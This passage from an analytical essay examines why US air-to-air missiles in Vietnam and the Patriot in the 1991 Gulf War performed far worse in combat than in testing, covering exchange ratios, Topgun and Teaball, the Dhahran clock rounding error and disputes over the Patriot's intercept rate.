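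This raises the question of whether test results are anything more than what the winning side agrees to accept. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie asking whether any part of the technical is "genuinely insulated from politics". His work was debated in the "science wars" of the 1990s, according to *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, an article from the Society for Social Studies of Science. In those disputes, scientists accused sociologists of treating facts as nothing more than social agreements.

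The argument does not support so strong a conclusion, because people can check judgements of similarity, at least in part. If testers suspect that carrier landings damage missiles, they can fire some that have been to sea and some that have not, and compare the results. They can also make the drone turn to see whether turning matters. Sometimes a check suggests that a difference is unimportant. The Navy and the Air Force followed different policies on testing missiles between flights, but when Naval Air Systems Command compared the two services' results in Southeast Asia, it found no clear evidence that the policy had much effect on combat performance. Testers can also use physics to predict some effects without combat data, such as that a missile must turn more sharply to hit a turning target than one flying straight.

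MacKenzie and Pinch could reply that each check depends on a further judgement, since a drone in a five-g turn still isn't a piloted MiG. That is true, but the remaining assumption is smaller and easier to defend than the one it replaced. The objection also applies to every prediction from experience, including predictions from combat. Naval Air Systems Command allowed for this by limiting its estimate of one kill for every ten firing attempts to "an environment similar to that in Southeast Asia".

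Their argument is more useful as a rule about the burden of proof. Anyone who uses a test result to predict performance in war should say which differences between the test and combat could matter and why they probably don't. A large sample doesn't remove this burden, because it doesn't show what effect the differences would have. By this standard, the prediction of 71 percent was weak even before the first Sparrow failed in combat. In 1964, planners could have listed low altitude, hard turns and carrier landings. Some other differences, such as radar interference within a formation, would have been much harder to foresee, and no such list is ever complete.

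MacKenzie also suggested that the people most likely to forget the assumptions are those who support a programme and use its results. They have little uncertainty about the measurements, while the people who produce them and outsiders who distrust the whole programme have a lot. He called this pattern the certainty trough. The Sparrow's history fits it fairly well. In 1958 Loughmiller and colleagues warned that their low-altitude radar figures were probably optimistic and that they knew little about the ground echoes in the tests behind them. They also complained of people who believed that a crew could go from detecting a target to launching a missile in three or four seconds. Seven years later, the missile's poor performance in combat shocked the services and the Department of Defense. This doesn't prove that the warnings failed to reach officials, who may have read them with only bombers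 in mind.

### Bombers or fighters

The most obvious defence of the tests is that they were meant for a different war. *The Phantom Menace* (Hankins, 2013) describes how the Air Force changed the meaning of "air superiority" after the Second World War. The term had meant clearing the sky of enemy fighters so that bombers could get through. By the 1950s Air Force leaders used it to mean stopping Soviet bombers, and they wanted fast aircraft that could destroy a bomber with a missile in one pass. The Navy wanted similar aircraft to protect its carriers. Hankins calls the F-4 "the perfect weapon for a war that never happened". For that war, a drone flying high and steady with a strong radar echo was a sensible test target.

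The planners still had evidence that they might have to fight a different war, because American pilots had fought MiGs at close range in Korea for most of three years. Hankins quotes a former Air Force secretary, Thomas Finletter, who dismissed Korea as "a special case" from which air power could learn little. In terms of the formula, the planners had recent data on how often fighters meet other fighters, and they set the share close to zero. The Navy had a better excuse than the Air Force, because it had asked for an aircraft to defend ships. The Air Force began flying the F-4 in 1963 and used it as its main fighter, so it needed to know how the missiles would perform against fighters, which the existing tests could not show.

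The defence also covers only some of the differences. Altitude, turning and radar echo depend on the target, and the testers chose them to suit a bomber. But rough handling and poor maintenance would have affected the Sparrow against any target. Fleet firings in the United States succeeded only 23 percent of the time.

That would have been a serious problem in the war the planners expected. An F-4 could carry four Sparrows. If each had a 71 percent chance of success and they failed independently, a bomber, possibly carrying a nuclear weapon, would survive all four less than 1 percent of the time. At 23 percent each, it would survive about 35 percent of the time. Since all four missiles depended on the same radar, the real chance of survival would probably have been higher.

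## Missile, crew or tactics: what the changes after 1968 show

President Johnson halted the bombing of North Vietnam on 31 October 1968, and American crews rarely met MiGs again until 1972. During the pause the Navy founded a school to teach its F-4 crews air combat, while the Air Force relied mainly on new equipment. When the fighting resumed, the Navy's exchange ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft it lost to them) rose to 12 to 1, and the Air Force's stayed at about 2 to 1. Many writers have concluded that poor training had been the main problem, although an exchange ratio doesn't measure how often a missile hits, and the Sparrow's kill probability hardly changed.

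### Three explanations

Steven Fino faults the missiles in *The Gun Resurrected*, arguing that engineers had neither designed nor tested the Sparrow or the Sidewinder for fights between fighters. *Combat Snap* (1974), by Project CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history programme, gives figures for one wing of F-4s in two kinds of conditions. On 2 and 6 January 1967, its crews met MiG-21s above 10,000 feet, over a layer of cloud. They could see the silver MiGs from far away and had time to lock their radars on. They launched 22 Sparrows and destroyed five MiGs, a kill probability of 23 percent per missile. Afterwards, mostly against MiG-17s turning hard at 500 to 5,000 feet, they launched 40 Sparrows and destroyed four MiGs, or 10 percent.

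Chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the January fights about one time in six, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves. But another wing fired 21 Sparrows below 8,000 feet without a kill, which supports the same conclusion. Bad conditions cannot explain the whole shortfall, since 23 percent is still far below the predicted hit rate of 71 percent.

Captain Ault's team blamed equipment and maintenance for most of the Navy's trouble, but it also thought that F-4 crews had too little practice in air combat. Training had shrunk. According to Hankins, Air Force pilots in the Korean War flew at least 45 training flights in air combat, while F-4 pilots flew ten in 1965 and nine in 1966. The Air Force also did not require any pilot to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one. Its fighter pilots averaged more than 500 hours in their type of aircraft when the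 air war began and only 240 by June 1968, according to Angevine.

The best evidence from before the pause that training mattered comes from the Navy's F-8 Crusader, an older fighter whose pilots regularly practised dogfighting. They shot down 14 MiGs and lost three aircraft, while Navy F-4 crews shot down 16 and lost seven. Both groups flew from carriers against the same enemy. But the F-8 also had guns and did not carry the Sparrow, so training may not explain all of the difference.

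Air Force analysts put more weight on surprise. They drew on Red Baron, a study commissioned by the Pentagon's research director to help choose development programmes for future fighters. Its first volume, *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), describes how teams from the Institute for Defense Analyses collected data on about 320 encounters. The teams relied mainly on interviews, because the aircraft carried no recording instruments and the services' official tallies disagreed. According to Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, an Air Force fact sheet, the Air Force analysts found that crews who lost their aircraft to MiGs had rarely seen the attacker. North Vietnamese controllers could watch an American formation on radar and guide a MiG-21 into position behind it. William Sayers, a former military analyst writing for HistoryNet in 2018, says that in 81 percent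 of American losses the crew noticed the attack too late or not at all.

Red Baron also supports the case for training. Its analysts found that crews assigned many kinds of mission seldom mastered air combat, and that few had practised against small, agile fighters. The analysts recommended training against captured enemy aircraft or realistic substitutes. The Air Force acted mainly on the finding about surprise.

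Each service was already inclined towards the answer it chose. The Air Force used a study meant mainly to guide research and development, and some of the F-8 pilots who helped Ault had already been campaigning for a fighter school. The historian Marshall Michel, whom Fino quotes, called the results a "Rorschach test" for the two services.

### What each service changed

The pause created a natural experiment, a comparison produced by events rather than designed by a researcher. Two services had flown the same fighter against the same enemy with poor results, and each then tried a different remedy.

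The Navy's school, Topgun, graduated its first class at Miramar in April 1969. Its instructors flew A-4 Skyhawks, small attack jets that could imitate a MiG. They had found that the F-4 could outclimb a MiG and, at high speed, match its turns, which most F-4 pilots did not know. They urged students to use the Sidewinder and avoid the Sparrow. By mid-1972 more than 200 naval aviators had taken the course and returned to the fleet.

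The Air Force brought in the F-4E with its built-in gun, a new Sidewinder called the AIM-9E, and Combat Tree, a device that picked up the MiGs' identification signals. CSBA's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* says Combat Tree could identify a MiG at up to 60 nautical miles, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect one. This partly solved the problem that had forced crews to close in and identify aircraft by sight. The Air Force did not form its first squadron to imitate MiGs in training until October 1972.

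Both services also had the AIM-7E-2, or "Dogfight Sparrow", which arrived in August 1968. Under ideal conditions crews could fire it from as close as 1,500 feet, compared with 3,300 for the previous model, and it performed better against turning targets.

The Air Force had already had one bad experience with a new missile. In May 1967 its new F-4Ds reached Southeast Asia carrying the heat-seeking AIM-4D Falcon instead of the Sidewinder. The Falcon had a small warhead and, unlike the Sidewinder, no proximity fuze. A pilot needed at least 4.2 seconds to prepare and launch it. Once he started the flow of coolant to the seeker he could not stop it, and after two minutes the missile was useless. One wing tried to fire 15 Falcons that summer, but five never left the aircraft and the other ten missed. Within three months the Air Force's Pacific command decided to go back to the old Sidewinder, which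 meant rewiring every F-4D.

### Exchange ratios and kills per missile

The table gives Hankins's count for the last 15 months before the pause and Angevine's for the 13 months after the fighting resumed. Hankins counts only F-4s.

| | August 1967 to October 1968 | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy F-4s | 8 kills, 5 losses (1.6 to 1) | 24 kills, 2 losses (12 to 1) |
| Air Force | 16 kills, 8 losses (2 to 1) | 48 kills, 24 losses (2 to 1) |

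From 1965 to 1968 the two services together shot down 118 MiGs and lost 55 aircraft, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The table's earlier figure for the Air Force makes its record look better than it was, because it leaves out the F-105 bombers that MiGs also shot down. Counting all aircraft types, Angevine credits the Air Force with only 27 kills for 24 losses between October 1967 and March 1968.

Kills per missile show a different pattern in the next table, which combines figures from Project CHECO and Angevine. Most of the figures are based on all firing attempts, including those in which the missile failed to launch.

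| Missile | Main user and period | Kills and firings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-7E Sparrow | Air Force, 1966–68 | 21 of 260 | 8% |
| AIM-7E-2 Sparrow | Both services, 1968–73 | 34 of 281 | 12% |
| AIM-4D Falcon | Air Force, 1967–68 | 5 of 48 | 10% |
| AIM-9B Sidewinder | Air Force, 1965–68 | 26 of 175 | 15% |
| AIM-9E Sidewinder | Air Force, September–December 1972 | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| AIM-9J Sidewinder | Air Force, September–December 1972 | 4 of 31 | 13% |
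| AIM-9G Sidewinder | Navy, 1972–73 | 23 of 50 | 46% |

The redesigned Sparrow's kill rate rose by at most four percentage points. Watts's totals imply 30 kills rather than 34 in the same 281 firings, or about 11 percent, which matches CSBA's rate for 1972–73. CSBA's Sidewinder rate also rose only slightly, from 16 to 19 percent, but it combines the Navy's excellent results with the Air Force's poor ones.

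An exchange ratio can change a great deal while kill probability stays the same, because it also depends on how often each side gets to shoot and how well the enemy shoots:

Exchange ratio = (n<sub>US</sub> × p<sub>US</sub>) / (n<sub>MiG</sub> × p<sub>MiG</sub>)

Here n is the number of shots each side fires and p is the kill probability per shot. Suppose American crews fire 200 missiles with a kill probability of 10 percent, and MiG pilots take 50 shots with a kill probability of 20 percent. The Americans win by 20 kills to 10, or 2 to 1. If better warning then lets American crews avoid most attacks, so that MiG pilots get only 10 shots, the ratio rises to 10 to 1 even though the American missile is no better than before.

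Something similar happened to the Air Force in 1972. At the end of July it opened Teaball, a control centre in Thailand that combined radar data with intercepted radio traffic, including conversations between MiG pilots and their controllers. Teaball's staff radioed the MiGs' positions to American crews. Sayers counts 26 kills and six losses for the Air Force from August onwards. Subtracting these from Angevine's totals leaves 22 kills and 18 losses for the earlier months, so the ratio rose from about 1.2:1 to more than 4:1.

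Over the same period, kills per missile fell. Project CHECO recorded 23 kills from 179 Air Force firings (13 percent) in the first seven months of 1972, and 11 from 155 (7 percent) between September and December. General John Vogt, who commanded the Air Force's part of the campaign, said that if you show an American pilot the enemy in time, "he'll shoot him down". The warnings saved American aircraft, but they did not make the missiles more likely to hit.

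Tactics also widened the gap between the two measures. Crews often fired several missiles in quick succession, sometimes only to make a MiG turn away from the bombers. A missile that only drives the MiG away counts as a miss, even if it saves an American aircraft.

### Objections to the Topgun account

The Navy's ratio of 12 to 1 comes from 24 kills and only two losses. If each fight were independent, that record would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from 3 to 1 to more than 100 to 1. Chance would produce an improvement that large over the Navy F-4s' record for 1965 to 1968 (16 kills and seven losses) about one time in 20. But the fights weren't independent. On 10 May 1972 Navy crews scored eight kills without a loss, seven of them against the older MiG-17. For the rest of the war Sayers counts 11 Navy kills and three losses, or 3.7 to 1, close to the Air Force's ratio with Teaball.

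Historians disagree on the counts. A Balloons to Drones review of the book *Sherman Lead* puts the Navy's ratio at 3 to 1 in 1968 and 6 to 1 in 1972, so it only doubled. Project CHECO lists 15 Air Force losses to MiGs from 1965 to 1968, but a footnote gives 35 from a signals intelligence report. CHECO credits the Air Force with 66 kills, so the ratio could be 4.4 to 1 or 1.9 to 1, depending on the loss count. Kill counts are uncertain too, because pilots overclaim in good faith. CSBA notes that in one period of the Korean War, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories over Russian-flown MiGs, when the Russians had lost 19.

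Sayers's main objection is that the services had different jobs. Air Force crews flew in from Thailand, and North Vietnamese radar could follow them for much of the way. They usually stayed close to the bombers and waited for an attack. Navy crews came from the sea, mostly to targets near the coast, and Red Crown, the warning service on the radar ships behind them, told them where the MiGs were. The Air Force had almost no radar cover in the area where air combat was most likely, according to Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer*.

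These advantages help explain why the Navy did better than the Air Force in 1972. They are less useful for explaining why the Navy did better in 1972 than in 1968, since it already had them in 1968. It had fitted its Red Crown ships with a better radar in early 1967, yet its F-4 crews managed only eight kills for five losses in the period that followed. The controllers' training did change, however. Angevine says that they learned to work closely with Topgun graduates and knew what information a pilot needed and when. This supports training as an explanation for the improvement, but it includes the controllers' training as well as what Topgun provided.

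The better Sidewinder is harder to rule out as an explanation. Navy crews scored 23 of their 24 kills in 1972–73 with Sidewinders, and the Navy's AIM-9G had a kill rate at least three times that of the Air Force's versions. Either the missile or the crews could account for the difference. To separate the two, Air Force crews would have had to fire the Navy's missile. The Air Force asked for the AIM-9G, but it didn't fit Air Force launchers and electronics.

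In interviews after the war, Air Force F-4 crews named the Navy's training as the first reason for its success. Their opinion deserves some weight because they knew what their own training had lacked, but they could not know how the Navy's missile would have performed if they had used it.

### Which explanation fits which loss

Surprise best explains the Air Force's poor exchange ratio. The ratio fell when MiG-21 pilots began their ambushes in August 1967 and recovered when Teaball began warning of them. At least three of the six aircraft the Air Force lost after Teaball began operating went down while the system wasn't working. Hankins concludes that Teaball improved results more than Topgun did, which seems right for the Air Force's losses.

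Surprise attacks explain little of the gap between missiles' performance in tests and in combat. A crew that never sees its attacker usually fires no missile, so its loss doesn't count as a missile miss.

The evidence suggests that the Sparrow did badly mainly because it was a poor missile used in conditions that did not suit it. Its kill rate stayed near one in ten despite a redesign for dogfights, a new fighter and better warning. Topgun graduates rarely used it, so their results with it can't be judged, but the aircrew stage in the Navy's table suggests that even perfect crews would have raised the rate by only about half. The Sparrow did much better in 1991, after engineers had replaced its vacuum tubes, though much else had also changed by then.

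Training probably explains part of the Navy's success with the Sidewinder. It also improved crews' choice of weapon, because Topgun's instructors judged the Sparrow by its combat record. Air Force crews still thought the Sparrow was the better missile in 1972 and used it for 30 of their 48 kills.

Testing had improved little by the time of the AIM-9J, the Air Force's last new Sidewinder of the war. In its first trials, 12 of 13 missiles succeeded. In a second series, all seven shots at small manoeuvring drones passed close enough to count as successes, but only four of nine did so against a drone converted from an F-104 fighter. The total of 11 successes in 16 shots was one fewer than the contract required. The Air Force had approved the missile for combat before the trials ended.

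In combat the AIM-9J scored four kills from 31 attempts. On 16 September 1972 two crews chased a MiG-21 that was flying almost straight at very low altitude. They fired eight AIM-9Js, and only the last one hit. Investigators then found that the missile's maximum range near the ground was much shorter than the Air Force had expected. The crews had been relying on a launch envelope that the tests had never properly established, and more practice with it would not have corrected the error.

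Between February and May 1973, after the ceasefire, crews in the Philippines fired 39 more AIM-9Js at drones that banked hard after launch, and 33 guided successfully. That May, the Air Force's Pacific headquarters called the AIM-9J "one of our most important air-to-air weapons".

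## Untested conditions: the Patriot before and during the 1991 Gulf War

The Air Force sent the AIM-9J into combat without properly measuring its range near the ground. An untested condition is one that occurs in use but never occurred in testing. Successful tests under other conditions, however many, give no direct evidence about it. Reweighting their results doesn't help either, because no kill probability was measured for the untested condition. Engineers may be able to calculate the effect of a different altitude or speed, but only if someone thinks to consider it.

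The Patriot faced several untested conditions within six weeks in 1991. Its targets usually broke apart on the way down, and they fell faster than the missiles its engineers had prepared for. Crews also left the equipment running for days at a time.

### The tests from 1983 to 1990

The Patriot's first operational test with combat troops went so badly that the Army's independent test agency ended it early. In *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War*, which draws on interviews with five of the programme's senior managers, Sherman (2003) writes that in 1977 the Army decided to bring production forward by about three years and dropped a planned round of developmental and operational tests to do so. When soldiers began operating production models for the test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 1983, the equipment kept breaking down and repairs took too long.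 Much of the trouble came from poor quality control at the factory.

The Army then postponed full production indefinitely. Raytheon, which made the Patriot and relied on it for about a fifth of its sales, overhauled its factory, added sensors to help operators find faults, and rewrote the manuals. In a new test from July to September 1984, the system was in working order more than 90 percent of the time, and the test agency rated the missile flights 100 percent.

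The 1983 trial exposed serious faults years before any Patriot went to war, as an operational test should. But both trials tested defence against aircraft. The Army had dropped an early requirement to stop ballistic missiles, partly because of the cost and difficulty and partly because its planners thought such missiles too inaccurate to be much of a threat to military targets.

Missile defence returned to the Patriot programme in 1985, with the Soviet SS-21 as the expected target. In September 1986 a Patriot with experimental PAC-1 software intercepted a Lance, an American battlefield missile similar to the SS-21. Sherman counts this as a success, though *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, says the test showed that a Patriot could knock a missile off course but was unlikely to destroy its warhead. In 1987 a Patriot intercepted another Patriot, which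 engineers had set up to fly like a modern tactical missile.

The PAC-2 upgrade was also meant to stop the longer-range SS-23. Engineers measured the spray of the upgrade's heavier pellets and tested its new fuze on targets approaching at various speeds and angles. The Army approved production in December 1988.

It is much less clear how many PAC-2s the Army fired at missiles, or which missiles it used as targets. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, prepared for Congress, Hildreth (1992) reports the Army's statement that engineering tests against missile targets before and during the build-up to the war were "completely successful". He does not give the number of tests or list the targets with that statement, and Sherman's account of the test programme does not give a number either. The Lance and the Patriot used as targets were both part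 of the earlier PAC-1 work.

A list of the PAC-2's test targets would be more useful than the number of successful tests. Many successes could show that the PAC-2 reliably hit missiles like those targets, but the list is needed to tell whether any of them resembled the missiles Iraq was about to fire.

The Army had also not finished the PAC-2's operational tests when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Only three of the missiles existed, and engineers at White Sands were using all three for testing. The missiles still had "experimental" stencilled on their sides when soldiers disconnected them from their instruments and sent them to Saudi Arabia with the first Patriot battery.

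### A target that broke apart

Iraq's al-Hussein was a Soviet Scud-B with longer fuel tanks and a much lighter warhead, about 300 kilograms instead of 1,000. These changes doubled its range to about 600 kilometres and made it descend faster. Sherman gives its speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missiles the PAC-2's engineers had in mind, so it was typically about a quarter faster. American planners had paid little attention to the Scud because the Soviet Union was replacing it with those newer missiles.

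The al-Hussein usually broke up during re-entry, as it reached thicker air. Sullivan and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which may have acted together. The missile re-entered faster than an ordinary Scud, so the air pushed on it harder. Its lighter warhead and longer body moved its centre of gravity backwards and made it less stable. It may also have come in at an angle to its direction of flight, with the air pushing on its side.

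A ballistic missile's range grows roughly with the square of its speed, and so does the air's force on it at a given altitude. An al-Hussein that flew twice as far as a Scud-B would therefore have met about twice the force on the way down, though Soviet engineers had designed its body for the shorter flight.

The break-up made it harder for a battery to choose its target. Each missile tended to separate into a warhead, fuel tanks and a motor, so five Scuds could look like fifteen on the radar screen. Crews called this "blossoming". If a battery could not tell the three pieces apart and fired at one at random, it would attack the warhead only a third of the time, so even with perfect interceptors its kill probability per engagement could not exceed 33 percent. To be sure of sending two interceptors at the warhead, the crew would have to fire six.

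The warhead section met less air resistance than the debris and tended to pull ahead of it, which gave crews some help in identifying it. But they had little time to wait for the two to separate, because a battery launched its interceptors less than a minute before impact.

At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war were fired at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. Those were at least 71 interceptors, each costing about a million dollars. At most 87 were left for real missiles, or about two for each of the roughly 44 engagements.

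Some of the false targets were unrelated to break-up. On 18 January 1991 television crews in Saudi Arabia filmed what they described as the first interception of a ballistic missile in war, and 25 years later the Army's air defence school commemorated it. Cotton and Lewis, in *The Global Missile Defense Race*, point out that Iraq fired no missile at that area until 20 January, so the battery had launched at a false alarm. Such mistakes are hard to produce on a test range, where defenders often know the target's characteristics and launch time in advance, as Cotton and Lewis note, and so don't have to decide whether a missile is coming.

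Guidance also suffered, because it relied on predicting the target's path. An intact missile falls along a smooth curve, but a broken one can spiral because air drags unevenly on its damaged body. The interceptor had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. A warhead that accelerates sideways at two g moves about 10 metres in the first second, so an interceptor that reacted a second late could explode too far away.

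The fuze had very little time to work. If the al-Hussein was falling at about 2,100 metres per second and the interceptor was climbing at about 1,000, the distance between them shrank by 10 metres in just over three milliseconds. The Army told the House committee's investigators that the fuze could detonate the warhead at up to six times the required distance. The area the pellets cover grows with the square of the distance, so at six times the distance only one thirty-sixth as many strike each square metre.

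Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the committee that a wartime team of experts from Israel, Raytheon and the US Army had identified two of these weaknesses. The Patriot could not distinguish the warhead from debris, and its fuze was ineffective at the high closing speed. The second finding is a little surprising, because the fuze would have had only about an eighth more time against an SS-21 or SS-23. If the team was right, either the fuze had almost no margin against the missiles it was designed for, or something besides speed, such as the warhead's irregular motion, was also interfering with it.

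These faults would all have lowered the kill rate, although analysts still dispute how many warheads the Patriots destroyed.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On the night of 25 February 1991, an al-Hussein missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, in eastern Saudi Arabia, that the US Army was using as a barracks. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit assigned to protect the nearby air base, did not fire at the missile. The Army traced the failure to a small rounding error in the battery's computer, and GAO's auditors confirmed this by examining the program's code.

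When the radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the system found an object inside the gate, it confirmed the track. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system could not follow the missile or engage it.

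The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after an hour it read 36,000. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. GAO does not print the stored value, but its figures match one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, with the remaining bit presumably used for the sign:

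838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

This is too small by about 0.0000000954. The computer therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3,600,000 times:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The range gate shifted by the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. The table gives GAO's figures for the clock error and the shift in metres. The last column extrapolates from Israeli data, which showed a shift of 20 percent of the gate after eight hours.

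| Hours of continuous running | Clock drift (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A shift of 50 percent puts the target at the edge of the gate, and the Patriot project office told GAO that the system would not track a Scud beyond that point. The percentages imply a gate about 275 metres across. After 100 hours, the Scud would have been about 550 metres beyond the gate's edge.

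The distances in the table assume a speed of 2,000 metres per second. The text of GAO's report gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The higher speed is probably better, since it falls within Sherman's range and Sullivan and colleagues also use it, but Alpha Battery would have lost the missile at either speed.

A slow clock does not necessarily cause this problem. A computer predicts a target's next position using the time between two clock readings, and if both readings are off by the same amount, subtraction removes the error. GAO's report does not explain why the error did not cancel. But because the shift grew the longer the system ran, some part of the program must have been using a more accurate time than another.

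### Why testing had not exposed the error

The Patriot's designers expected a battery to move often to avoid detection, operating for only a few hours at each site. After four hours, the clock had drifted by 0.014 seconds. An aircraft at Mach 2, the fastest target they had planned for, would travel about 9 metres in that time. Testers who ran the system as intended would have had no reason to notice the drift.

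In the Gulf, the targets were three times as fast, and the batteries ran for longer because they stood in fixed positions to guard cities, ports and airfields. The shift is proportional to speed multiplied by running time, so a battery that ran 25 times as long against a target three times as fast had a shift 75 times as large. A test against faster targets would still have missed the problem if it had lasted only an afternoon.

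In the 1984 trial, the system was operational more than 90 percent of the time over several weeks, but it may not have run for long without a restart. A crew can restart a battery every morning and still keep it available nearly all the time, and each restart sets the clock back to zero.

An endurance test would have been cheap compared with a missile firing, because engineers could have left a battery switched on for a week and given it a simulated Scud to track each day without using any interceptors. The Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot only after the deaths at Dhahran. The break-up of the al-Hussein would have been much harder to test, since engineers would have needed a target missile that broke up in the same way.

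### Adapting the Patriot during the crisis

The Patriot's defenders can fairly say that no test programme covers every enemy, and that the important thing is how quickly engineers can adapt. Sherman presents the PAC-2 as a success for this reason. In August 1990 the project's deputy manager telephoned Raytheon and told it to speed up production, weeks before there was a contract. The factories ran around the clock. When American warhead production fell about two months behind, the project office had parts flown in from Germany every day. The stock grew from three missiles to more than 400 by January 1991.

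Software engineers worked 16-hour days to prepare the system for a faster target. They could do this because much of the Patriot's guidance depended on software they could rewrite rather than on fixed hardware. Between August and February, the project office issued six modifications. After a heavy attack on Riyadh on the night of 21 January, one new version helped the system separate real targets from debris. Many batteries also switched to manual launching, which required a crew member to approve each shot.

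Sherman's account relies heavily on people who ran the programme and had reason to remember it favourably, but the basic facts are not in doubt. The adaptation was impressive for an emergency effort, and without it there would have been no defence against Scuds in January 1991.

The software updates do less to justify confidence in the test results. Engineers could allow for the al-Hussein's speed before the war because they knew about it, but they corrected for debris only after missiles had started to fall. Each update also made the fielded system less like the one that had passed the tests, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

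The project office corrected the Patriot's clock error during the war, but the new software reached Dhahran a day after the strike. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the project office received their data on the shifting range gate. It released corrected software within five days, but wartime transport was slow, and the software did not arrive until 26 February.

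The project office did not work out how long a battery could run before the error made it useless, though simple proportion would have given the answer, about 20 hours. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual and assumed that other crews switched their systems off more often. On 21 February they sent a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how many hours were too many. Alpha Battery began its final run around that time.

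A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. If the message had specified a restart every 12 hours, the shift would never have exceeded about 82 metres, or 30 percent of the gate.

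## What counts as an intercept: the dispute over the Patriot's record

Nobody disputes the outcome at Dhahran on 25 February 1991, because a Scud warhead exploded in a barracks full of soldiers. Most of the other engagements left much less evidence. Many of the Scuds that the Army later counted as destroyed had come down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas, and the first reports of success came from the Patriot's own computer. There was little ground truth, which is evidence from outside the system being judged, such as a crater or a recovered warhead. As a result, in 1999 the Army still credited the Patriot with destroying about half of the warheads it engaged, while George Lewis and Theodore Postol, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), could not find one clear case of a destroyed warhead.

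### Four ways to score an engagement

People who claimed success for the Patriot did not always mean the same thing. The weakest criterion was that an interceptor had detonated near its target. If the interceptor's signals stopped when the computer expected its warhead to go off, a symbol appeared on the operator's screen and the system logged a probable kill. The Army's post-war studies used stricter criteria. In a warhead kill, the Patriot destroyed the incoming warhead or made it a dud. In a mission kill, it diverted the missile so that it did no significant damage in the defended area. The Army also counted two warheads that exploded weakly as mission kills. Other analysts asked whether Israeli cities suffered less damage once they had Patriots, rather than judging individual intercepts.

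An engagement can pass one of these tests and fail another, as four hypothetical cases show.

| What happens | Probable kill logged | Warhead kill | Mission kill | Damage in defended area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Patriot bursts 40 metres away and the warhead explodes in empty desert | Yes | No | No | None |
| The blast pushes the warhead off course and it explodes outside the area | Yes | No | Yes | None |
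| Pellets disable the fuze and the dud falls through a roof | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| The Patriot misses by 600 metres, but the warhead was already faulty and does not explode | No | No | No | Little |

In the last case, a scorer who finds only the unexploded warhead may credit the Patriot with a kill. This could have happened in 1991, because the House Committee on Governmental Operations found that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds or burned only partly. Searchers recovered four duds during the war. The first had landed in Israel before the Patriots arrived, and Patriots engaged the other three. But Patriots engaged about 44 of the roughly 80 Scuds that reached Israel or Saudi Arabia. Even if they never disabled a warhead, there was about a 39 percent chance that at least three of the four duds would be among the engaged missiles.

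### From 96 percent to 9

In March 1991 the Army reported that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, or 96 percent. According to MIT Technology Review, President George H. W. Bush called the Patriot "proof positive that missile defense works", and Congress doubled funding for national missile defence to more than $800 million in 1992. The Army lowered its claimed interception rate to 69 percent in May 1991 and to 59 percent in April 1992.

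The House committee, which held a hearing on the Patriot that April, gives a longer series: 100 percent during the war, then 96, 80, 70, 52, 25 and 9. Its figures fall further than the Army's mainly because they don't all measure the same thing.

| Rate per engagement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 96% | All intercepts claimed in March 1991 |
| 80% | Probably warheads destroyed over Saudi Arabia only |
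| 69 or 70% | All successes claimed in May 1991 |
| 59 to 61% | Warhead kills and mission kills, April 1992 |
| 52% | Warhead kills only, April 1992 |
| 25% | Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence |
| 9% | High-confidence kills with the strongest evidence, according to GAO |

The committee does not explain the 80 percent figure. But in their 2000 reply to their critics, Lewis and Postol quote a Raytheon engineer who had used a figure of more than 80 percent for Saudi Arabia alone. About 28 of the engagements took place there and 16 over Israel, so rates of 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 69 percent overall would imply about 50 percent in Israel.

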